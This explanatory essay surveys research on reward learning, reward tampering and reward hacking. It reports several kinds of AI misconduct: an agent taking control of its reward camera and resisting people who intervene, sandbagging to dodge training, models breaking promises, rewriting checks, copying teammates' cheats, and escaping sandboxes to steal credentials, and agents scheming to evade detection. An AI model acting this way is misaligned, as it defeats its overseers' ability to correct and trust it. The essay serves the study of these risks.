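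Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choices make no difference, on average, to the reward function it will learn. It is uninfluenceable if the learned reward depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on what the parents might say.

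| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes |

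In the first case, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and this can lead to choices that are bad by any standard. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 2, whichever career follows. Asking her yields 10 − 2 = 8 and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But whichever career is right, the child would have been 2 better off asking the father and then pursuing that career.

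In the second case the child can't change the average result. But if the parents disagree, the answer still depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world determines which career is right.

An agent can still have a reason to interfere with its reward when the process that sets it is unriggable. In a chess example, a coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns reward if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because, with or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

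Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards, and so the same best behaviour. The chess agent therefore has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also loses on purpose. Making the process uninfluenceable prevents an agent from steering what it learns, but doesn't ensure that the agent learns from the right facts.

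Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed, harmless policy. The child could always go by what the mother would have said if asked, and would then gain nothing by asking the father. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent must predict events that never happened, and that it may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the harmless policy. The agent also has a reason to seek information about the right reward, which could lead it to interrogate people forcefully.

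### Would an advanced agent intervene?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would probably interfere with how their reward is provided. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. The example assumes that the problem of finding the right reward is already solved. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent, which learns how its actions affect the number and tries to raise it.

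The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Its experience fits both explanations, because the two numbers are always the same in normal training. The agent could test which explanation is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it loses one step's reward by running the test. If its reward is the number the camera sees, the card adds 0.4 per step, or about 400 in all. The test is worthwhile if the agent thinks this explanation has more than a 0.15% chance of being right. The test would also succeed, since the number does reach the agent through the camera. The agent would then gain by controlling the camera and stopping anyone who might remove the card. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect it to keep spending resources on making its reward more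 secure, with catastrophic results for people.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world.
- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and recognises when an experiment is worth its cost.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation that its designers intended.
- Testing the two explanations costs little.
- The agent has enough possible actions that some way of intervening exists.
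- It can win a contest with people who try to stop it.

Training may not produce an agent that pursues reward at all, an objection that also applies to Dewey's argument against reward. The assumption about bias is also open to dispute. Hibbard tries to build in a preference for the state of the world over the signal, but ordinary training data can't supply this preference, because both explanations fit the data equally well. The argument also applies only to an agent that acts in the world while it is still receiving reward. A language model that has finished training gains no reward by interfering with a camera.

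The last two assumptions depend on the agent's abilities and surroundings. A chess program that can only choose moves has no way to hold up a card. *The Veto Variable* fairly calls the argument a limiting-case analysis. The argument gives reasons to expect tampering from very capable agents, but no estimate of when it would begin. Cohen also discusses agents that avoid the problem because they don't meet all of the argument's assumptions. Some look only a short way ahead, some are pessimistic about unfamiliar situations, and some imitate people.

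### What guarantees would have to cover

Reward hacking in coding tasks is well documented in leading models, according to *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some models have knowingly gone against what their users wanted.

The agenda calls for proofs of when agents can't game their rewards, as well as experiments. For reward models, it calls for theories that cover both human errors of judgement and the model's own errors on new cases. It suggests representing the human judge as someone who sees only part of the situation or has much less time than the system. It also calls for ways to measure when a reward model's scores disagree with separate evaluations.

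Some of the dangers on the agenda involve no tampering with the reward. In exploration hacking, a system holds back its best answers so that training won't change its behaviour. The reward process works perfectly, but the system controls which of its actions are scored. UK AISI wants ways to detect this and to prevent it without making learning much slower. Another danger arises when many answers would earn full reward. A misaligned system could pick a correct program that also leaves an opening for a later attack, so UK AISI also wants methods that make the system choose at random among good answers.

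In the agenda, UK AISI also asks for a theory of what happens when developers fix flawed training environments one at a time. It knew of no earlier work on this question. Suppose a set of environments contains 100 flaws, of which 90 are easy to notice. After developers fix those 90, they may see no more reward hacking, but any remaining unearned reward comes from the 10 flaws they are least likely to find.

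## Does a trained system come to want its reward?

A machine would cover a camera to raise its score only if it cared about the score. Ring and Orseau's agents care about it by definition, but engineers who train a language model don't write that aim into it. They reward some outputs and not others, and any aims the model has result from that process.

### What a reward does to a policy

Turner argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that trained systems usually don't pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A trash-collecting robot of this kind would leave the trash on the floor if it could press its own reward button instead. The argument mainly concerns algorithms that adjust a policy directly. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, uses a formula called the policy gradient:

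θ ← θ + α*G* ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*).

- θ (theta) stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers that training changes.
- π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*.
- ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely.
- *G* is the return that followed the action, and α is a step size.

Suppose a robot facing some trash is equally likely to pick it up or ignore it. Its policy stores one number for each option and converts the numbers to probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. If the learning rate α is 0.4 and the robot picks up the trash for a return of 1, the probability of picking it up rises to 60%. A return of 5 would instead raise it to 88%, and a return of 0 would leave it at 50%. The return scales the change, but the policy never receives it as an input, and the formula doesn't require the stored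 numbers to represent reward.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see what follows. Suppose the robot learns, correctly, that a person presses a button whenever it puts trash away. If the robot pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it in future. A robot that cares about putting trash away gains nothing from this, and has a reason to avoid the button, because it would end up pressing the button instead of putting trash away.

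Some object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything correlated with reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest return, but the proofs require far more exploration than is realistic, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

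The formula supports a slightly weaker claim than Turner's original essay, which said that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Turner withdrew that claim in November 2022 because it is not true in general. The update makes the action more likely through whichever parameter change does so most readily, and that may not be a change to the computation that produced the action.

The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise reward by definition, but doesn't think AIXI is a guide to trained systems.

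### Running right and refusing drugs

The robot that chases dark specks instead of dirt has learned the wrong aim from a reward that may be exactly right. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic example, an experiment that Langosco and others published in 2022. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, and running right earned the same return in every training level.

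Designers can easily fix this case by putting the coin elsewhere in one level out of ten. An agent that always runs to the right-hand end might miss the coin in those levels, while an agent that seeks the coin will still find it. But the designers have to think of moving the coin, and a household robot's training contains far more coincidences than a video game does.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the clearer example of the many people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains' reward systems would respond strongly to the drug. But people plan with a learned estimate of how good things are, which corresponds to a value function, and these people's estimate for the drug is low.

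For example, the drug might give a reward of 10 while someone's estimate for taking it is −5. The usual learning rule corrects an estimate only after the action is taken, so a person who never takes the drug keeps the estimate of −5. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later consequences, four doses would make the estimate positive. Some people change their reward to match their estimate, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

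This is sensible from the person's point of view, but Byrnes asks readers to imagine being the programmer who wrote the reward function. An agent that avoids the experiences that would correct its aims, or edits its reward to protect those aims, is hard to predict. If it plans to copy itself onto outside computers, a negative reward afterwards comes too late to prevent it. Turner had concluded from the same gap between reward and aims that wireheading was never very likely. In Byrnes's example, the gap also weakens the designers' main means of control.

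### Why a capable model might aim at reward

If a robot has no concept of reward early in training, it has no thoughts about reward for an update to strengthen. A language model could have such thoughts, because it is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and software tests before it receives its first reward. Turner's essay did not analyse this case. Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely.

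*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), the full paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives further reasons to expect reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward helps in many training environments, unlike a narrow skill such as writing sonnets. Developers are also using more reinforcement learning, and their models are getting better at recognising when they are in training. Turner had considered the first point in 2022 and replied that varied training favours doing the tasks just as strongly as it favours seeking reward.

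Højmark and colleagues also doubt that varied training would remove the problem. Designers can move a coin away from the right-hand wall, but they can't easily build a training environment in which satisfying the grader earns less reward than doing what they intended, because the grader gives the reward. If they find a case where the grader is wrong and fix it, a model that seeks approval will do what the improved grader rewards.

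Reward on the present task is only one aim that would survive this kind of training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might instead want each of its actions reinforced, or want to be deployed, regardless of reward. Models with these different aims could behave the same way during training and differently afterwards. A model that wants to be deployed might give up reward on a task if that made its deployment more likely.

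### Do current models seek reward?

As long as a grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader acts the same as one that does what its developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks that gave them different beliefs about the grader. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because models may disbelieve statements in a prompt or recognise them as a test.

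Their measure, the grader gap, is

rate of *f* (grader prefers *f*) − rate of *f* (grader prefers the opposite),

where *f* is some behaviour and the rival authority always disagrees with the grader. A model that ignores the grader has no positive gap, and one that always obeys it has a gap of 100 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its task.

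| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the first column shows. Believing that honesty earned reward made it keep its promise in most cases, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

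Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so a general increase in obedience is an unlikely explanation. The measure also gave the expected results on models with known aims. When the researchers trained a model to please users, its largest gap on short programming tasks was in favour of users. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

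The o3 results come from unreleased checkpoints, so they don't show how the finished product behaves. They also don't establish the model's motive, since it might want approval for its own sake or seek approval to prevent training from changing some other aim. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning rejected the common view that the model just wanted reward on the current task, and concluded that "we can't tell what it is". Breaking a promise in order to finish a task also doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, since the model does finish the task. The promise test shows only that, late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

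### What models learn from cheating

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in training can lead to much wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe that study and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers taught a model about certain cheats, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a success code before the tests could run. Models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

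Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models and three cheats. When they taught the cheats through documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two GPT-OSS models did not. Misbehaviour beyond the cheats varied between tests and runs. One run of the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in at most 5.5% on each of three other tests. A second run with a different random seed framed a colleague in 39%. The version trained without working cheats also became slightly more likely to misbehave, so cheating may not explain the whole increase. The increase was clearer for the larger Olmo model.

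Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model can easily memorise three cheats, and that a greater variety might lead it to learn a general habit of seeking reward. Later work at Anthropic fits this idea. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat in. They think an ordinary training run could plausibly look like this if its developers had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

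The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making bioweapons, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never attacked anything without permission. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent real security incidents.

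But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. It therefore looked safe on ordinary alignment tests. It comes closer to Turner's reward optimiser than the o3 checkpoints do. Nobody had to tell it to maximise reward, although its developers deliberately chose flawed environments.

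Other models have generalised much less. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some cheats through reinforcement learning alone and occasionally found new ones, but showed no broader misbehaviour. Successful cheating was rare in that experiment, so the model had little to generalise from.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also start cheating without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on released models whose parameters stayed fixed. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by cheating to pass the test. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code and see whether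 the system had accepted it.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record and a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

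These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. Vaid suggests two explanations for the large differences. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The cheat also gives agents a method, because it is the only passing code they can see, which would explain why most of them still copied it with that line added.

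The effect carried over to new problems, but mainly within the same conversation, so the agents' tendency to cheat depended largely on what was in their context. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

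Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. None of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. The models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

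Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can find one on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes a group of agents proving theorems. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

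### The same reward with different results

Some experiments keep the reward the same and change the context. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that it may cheat. The model still cheats and earns reward for it, but it no longer breaks a rule. Golechha and colleagues think that misbehaviour spreads beyond cheating when a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If so, permission to cheat should prevent the spread, because the model has done nothing bad.

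Højmark and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's from November 2025, in which this partly worked, but note that models can still generalise badly. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the benefit. They trained the smaller Olmo model six times, with different instructions about cheating each time. It learned to cheat every time, and on two of the tests the most misbehaviour came from runs with inoculation prompts. They used each set of instructions only once, so the differences could be due to chance.

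A model can learn to cheat from honest answers. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), a project that Turner mentored, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test and a prompt urging it to pass the tests by any means. It cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest answers, 146 in all, and trained the model on them without the prompt. The model then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Training it on the same kind of honest answers with the prompt included made it cheat less.

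The reasoning that came before the answers probably explains this. In 32% of the honest examples, the reasoning included a stated intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it included the observation that a test was wrong. Training on these examples reinforced the reasoning along with the answer. The researchers did not try training on the answers alone, which would have tested this explanation. They also used supervised training on selected examples instead of reinforcement learning, and doubt that the effect explains cheating by today's leading models. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples, though still more than when the prompt stayed in.

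Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training a model on documents that discuss its tendency to reward hack, but contain no cheating, can also make it reward hack more or less often.

Designers therefore can't infer a system's aims from its reward function alone, even if that function is exactly right. A language model's aims also depend on what it has already read, what its instructions permit and how it reasons before answering. So a theory of reward needs a theory of how training generalises, one that predicts which of several equally rewarded aims a system will learn. It should predict whether a model that learns to cheat will misbehave everywhere, as in Anthropic's first study, or only where it sees a grader, like Hacker-Opus.

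## What can evolution and the brain teach about where rewards come from?

People and other animals are born with rewards that nobody designed. Eating feels good to a hungry animal and injuries hurt because ancestors that responded in these ways left more offspring. Having offspring would be a poor reward to learn from, since an animal may live for years before it has any. Some computer scientists have imitated evolution by searching for rewards that make a learner succeed. Steven Byrnes wants to copy what evolution produced, by finding out which rewards in the brain make people kind.

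### The optimal reward problem

Most work on reinforcement learning uses the designer's measure of success as the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. A fitness function, *F*, scores a learner's whole life, as reproductive success does in nature, while the learner learns only from its reward function, *r*. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

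*r** = arg max_*r* E[*F*(*h*)], where *h* ∼ ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩ and *M* ∼ *P*.

- *A*(*r*) is the learner, with its particular algorithm, memory and settings, using the reward *r*.
- *M* is an environment, and *P* gives the probability of each environment the learner might live in.
- *h* is the history of one life, meaning everything that happens to that learner in that environment.
- E is the average over environments and chance events.

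The formula contains two kinds of adaptation. The learner adapts to its own environment during its life, and the search adapts the reward between lives to what the environments have in common. Lee and colleagues use a language model to write the reward code. Their definition of reward design builds on this formula but replaces fitness with a score for following an instruction.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account of one of the experiments. A simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. To eat, it has to open a closed box and take the food at the next step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds 1 to the animal's fitness. In the harder version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues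 tried 54,000 reward functions and compared the best one with the best one that depended only on eating.

| Situation | Best reward found | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other time | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward, opening a box is worth 0.04 more than doing nothing, even if the box is empty. The animal therefore spends the first half of its life opening boxes, which looks like play, and has already learned about them when the food appears. It also learns to run between the two boxes. An animal rewarded only for eating has to learn about boxes after the food appears, and then mostly stays beside one, waiting for it to close.

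Real animals behave similarly. Hungry rats will cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in rewards for exploring, and that these differ from rewards for food only in how directly they serve reproduction.

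They also used Hungry Thirsty, the small world in which many of Booth and colleagues' experts later failed. Fitness depends only on eating, but every reward function that beat the best eating-only reward also penalised thirst, because a thirsty agent can't eat. The best penalty was about 0.04 per step. Much larger penalties made the agent drink so often that it had too little time to eat.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

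If the search includes the designer's own measure as a candidate, the optimal reward can't do worse than that measure on average. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) that it will often do better, because real learners are limited in what they can see, remember or plan.

In their example, a simulated bird hunts for a worm in three dead-end corridors. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it, and it has no record of which corridors it has checked. Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards that combined a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bird gets no bonus for repeating an action immediately, and 0.9 for repeating one it last took ten steps ago.

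| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6 |
| Earns reward only for eating | 0.009 |
| Earns reward for eating (weight 0.15) and for variety (weight 0.99) | 75 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked and plans accordingly | 115 |

Rewarding the bird for eating matches the designer's goal exactly, but the bird then does far worse than if it acted at random. This is probably because it returns to the place where it last ate, which is the one place the next worm never appears. The bonus partly makes up for the memory the bird lacks.

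In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. When it couldn't plan at all, it acted at random under any reward. When it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, rewarding it only for eating was optimal. When it could plan only a few steps ahead, the bonus helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would never need a reward different from its designer's goal.

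The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the goal, which helps explain why Booth and colleagues' rankings of rewards changed so much between algorithms. For the same reason, a reward can become outdated as the learner changes. A bird that learned to plan perfectly would do better without the bonus, which would distract it from worms.

The optimal reward problem defines a good reward precisely, but finding one requires running the learner with many candidate rewards. The designer also has to supply *F*, the measure of success, which is the hard part for a household robot or a chatbot. The approach suits projects where success is easier to measure than to achieve. For example, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a search for programs that score how interesting a new mathematical concept is. The best program is the one whose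 scores, used as rewards, lead to the most progress on a separate long-term objective.

A search also selects rewards only for the situations it includes. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this with rewards for four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. After 1,560 training runs, the reward chosen by the main search method helped agents on a task outside the search, but they solved it in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents with a reward built around that task's key and locked door solved it in all 20.

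Metoyer then took one of the tasks from the search and added a button that rewarded the agent by resetting its needs. The average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than with no added reward. The rats that pressed a bar for electrical stimulation had a similar weakness, because none of their ancestors had encountered an electrode.

### Byrnes's call for a field of reward function design

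Singh and colleagues complained that the theory of reinforcement learning was "completely insensitive to the source of rewards". Byrnes made much the same complaint in 2025, writing that a 300-page textbook on the subject probably has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. Yet the reward is a tiny part of the code with an enormous effect. If a programmer reverses its sign in a program that learns the board game Othello, the program becomes very good at losing.

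Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI mostly study how the brain learns rather than what it finds rewarding. He thinks the cortex and basal ganglia do much of the learning, while the human reward function is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and includes innate responses such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". He wants a field of reward function design, in which researchers would draw on neuroscience and AI research to study which rewards, if any, would lead a very capable AI to care about people.

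He doesn't think searching for a reward can replace this work. If a designer can adjust a reward in 100 ways and every setting produces a dangerous AI, a better search won't help. Designers need theory to find a set of options that includes at least one good reward, and he cites human kindness as evidence that good rewards exist.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), his hypothesis about that kindness has two main parts. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward comes from thinking that someone you like or admire thinks well of you. People learn to imagine this approval when they are alone, and Byrnes believes pride and the wish to live up to one's principles develop from it.

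Byrnes thinks an AI would need both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. With Sympathy Reward alone, a powerful AI might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, much as Hibbard's machine would have altered people to make them easier to satisfy. Approval Reward might lead it to respect what people want for themselves. The same brain circuits make people enjoy seeing enemies suffer and want to provoke them, and Byrnes would leave those responses out of an AI.

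### Rewarding a thought

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. A program that tests code is behaviorist, and so is a reward model that scores a chatbot's answer. A reward for curiosity is not, because it depends on what the agent already knows. Sympathy Reward isn't either, because it depends on what a person believes about a friend, possibly one in another country.

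He uses the example of a spider to explain how a thought could produce a reward. The brainstem can recognise a large spider by sight and respond with a negative reward, but it cannot directly detect an equally dangerous spider that is out of view. Suppose that seeing spiders has taught someone a value of −10 for being near one, and that an unseen spider is similar enough to start at −8. If the reward for an unseen spider is 0, the usual learning rule with a step size of 0.1 brings the estimate to about −1 after 20 occasions, and the person would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

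People don't learn this, and Byrnes suggests that the brain also generalises before it computes the reward. A predictor learns which thoughts usually accompany the sight of a spider. When those thoughts occur with no spider in view, the predictor triggers a real negative reward, so the estimate stays near −8.

He proposes a similar mechanism for people. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch train a predictor of when another person is present. When nobody is there, the predictor keeps working but stops learning, so it doesn't learn that absent people don't matter. This could explain why most people would refuse to press a button that hurts aliens too far away for anyone ever to meet. They find the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant in itself. An AI with a behaviorist reward would have no such response unless somebody could observe the harm and punish it.

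To give an AI this kind of reward, engineers would have to find the concept of a suffering person inside its network and connect it to the reward function. Nothing in a trained network is labeled, which is the problem Byrnes raised about learning human preferences.

### Fitting aims to the reward

Training gradually shapes an agent's aims to fit its reward, a process Byrnes calls sculpting. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the danger of fitting the aims so closely that they also reflect the reward's flaws. If human feedback is part of the reward, an agent whose aims match the reward perfectly might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback.

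The obvious remedy is to stop shaping the aims at some point, but they may then be a poor fit for situations the agent meets later. Someone bitten by a dog in childhood may avoid dogs for life and never learn that most are friendly. An AI might learn to respect private letters and then encounter a machine that reads thoughts, when nothing in its training settles whether thoughts are private too. Goal misgeneralisation can also leave the agent with a wrong aim that further training would have corrected.

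In 2025 Byrnes linked kindness to the pauses in learning that protect a person's concern for people who are absent. In his 2026 notes he says he overstated the link, because pausing by itself produces phobias and caution. In his view, kindness depends on the reward responding to the right thing, such as the belief that the aliens are happy. He finds both continuing and halting learning unsatisfactory, but leans towards continuing because people's values also keep changing.

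### Does training punish lying or getting caught?

Byrnes wants rewards that depend on an agent's internal states mainly because of an argument in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025). A reward function based only on behaviour can punish only the lies it detects, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest. Byrnes expects a capable agent with this aim to scheme, that is, to seem cooperative while looking for a chance to do serious harm, such as secretly copying itself to outside computers to gain power.

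Some arithmetic shows where the argument is strong. Suppose an honest answer earns 0, an undetected lie earns 1, and a detected lie earns −10. If the grader catches 90% of lies at random, lying earns −8.9 on average, so honesty is the best policy. But a capable agent may be able to tell which lies the grader will miss. It then gains by lying whenever it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure of getting away with it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises this threshold to 99.9%. If some lies are certain to succeed, no finite penalty makes honesty the best policy in every case.

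This calculation gives the best policy for the reward, but training may not find it. A model that begins honest and never tries lying is never rewarded for it. Byrnes replies that dishonesty comes in degrees, from flattery to manipulation and from leaving out a detail to covering one's tracks, so an agent will sometimes earn reward for small acts of dishonesty that nobody notices. He compares the result to a child who enjoys climbing a hill and then wants to go to outer space.

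Developers could also set honeypots, traps that tempt the agent to misbehave and punish it if it does. Byrnes thinks this would only teach it to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave if a riot kills the guards and a bus is waiting outside. But this comparison assumes part of the conclusion, because the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment. An AI might not want to escape at all, in which case the traps wouldn't be teaching it to hide that desire.

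Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so training should favour the simpler rule. Byrnes answers that game-playing systems easily learn exceptions that affect reward. In Pac-Man, for example, touching a ghost is bad unless the ghost is blue.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised stronger objections in the comments. Byrnes had argued that AI assistants that help monitor the agent would make mistakes. Shah replied that they only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, and accused Byrnes of assuming flawless attackers and flawed defenders. Byrnes accepted this counterargument and revised that part of the essay. He still maintains that occasional missed violations would teach the agent to want to get away with more, even if the assistants prevented it from doing so.

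Shah also pointed out that each reward covers a limited period. Seizing power helps an agent only if the benefit comes within that period, which was usually short. Byrnes thinks this limit won't hold for agents that plan as people do, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. Shah concluded only that scheming might happen. That seems right, since the argument depends on how training generalises.

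The experiments on current models support the same conclusion. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept or broke its promise depending on which it predicted the grader would reward, and Hacker-Opus behaved well when it detected no clear grader. But another model learned some cheats in training and did not misbehave more widely.

Rewards based on an agent's internal states could fail in the same way. One commenter noted that the agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, so that its rule became "be honest unless the detector will miss it". Byrnes accepts that this argument applies to some of these rewards, including curiosity, and has not yet shown which ones it doesn't apply to.

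### Language models since 2025

Byrnes developed these ideas for what he calls brain-like AGI, a future system that would learn and plan using methods similar to the brain's. He thought they applied less well to the language models of 2025. In July of that year he wrote that most of these models' abilities came from learning to predict text, and that training on human judgements made them more polite but slightly less capable. He also argued that language models can't found and run companies as people can, and that a person can learn to drive with only about 30 hours of practice.

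Some of these remarks now look dated, because language models in late 2026 work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This doesn't show that they learn as quickly as people do, so the comparison with a learner driver may still hold.

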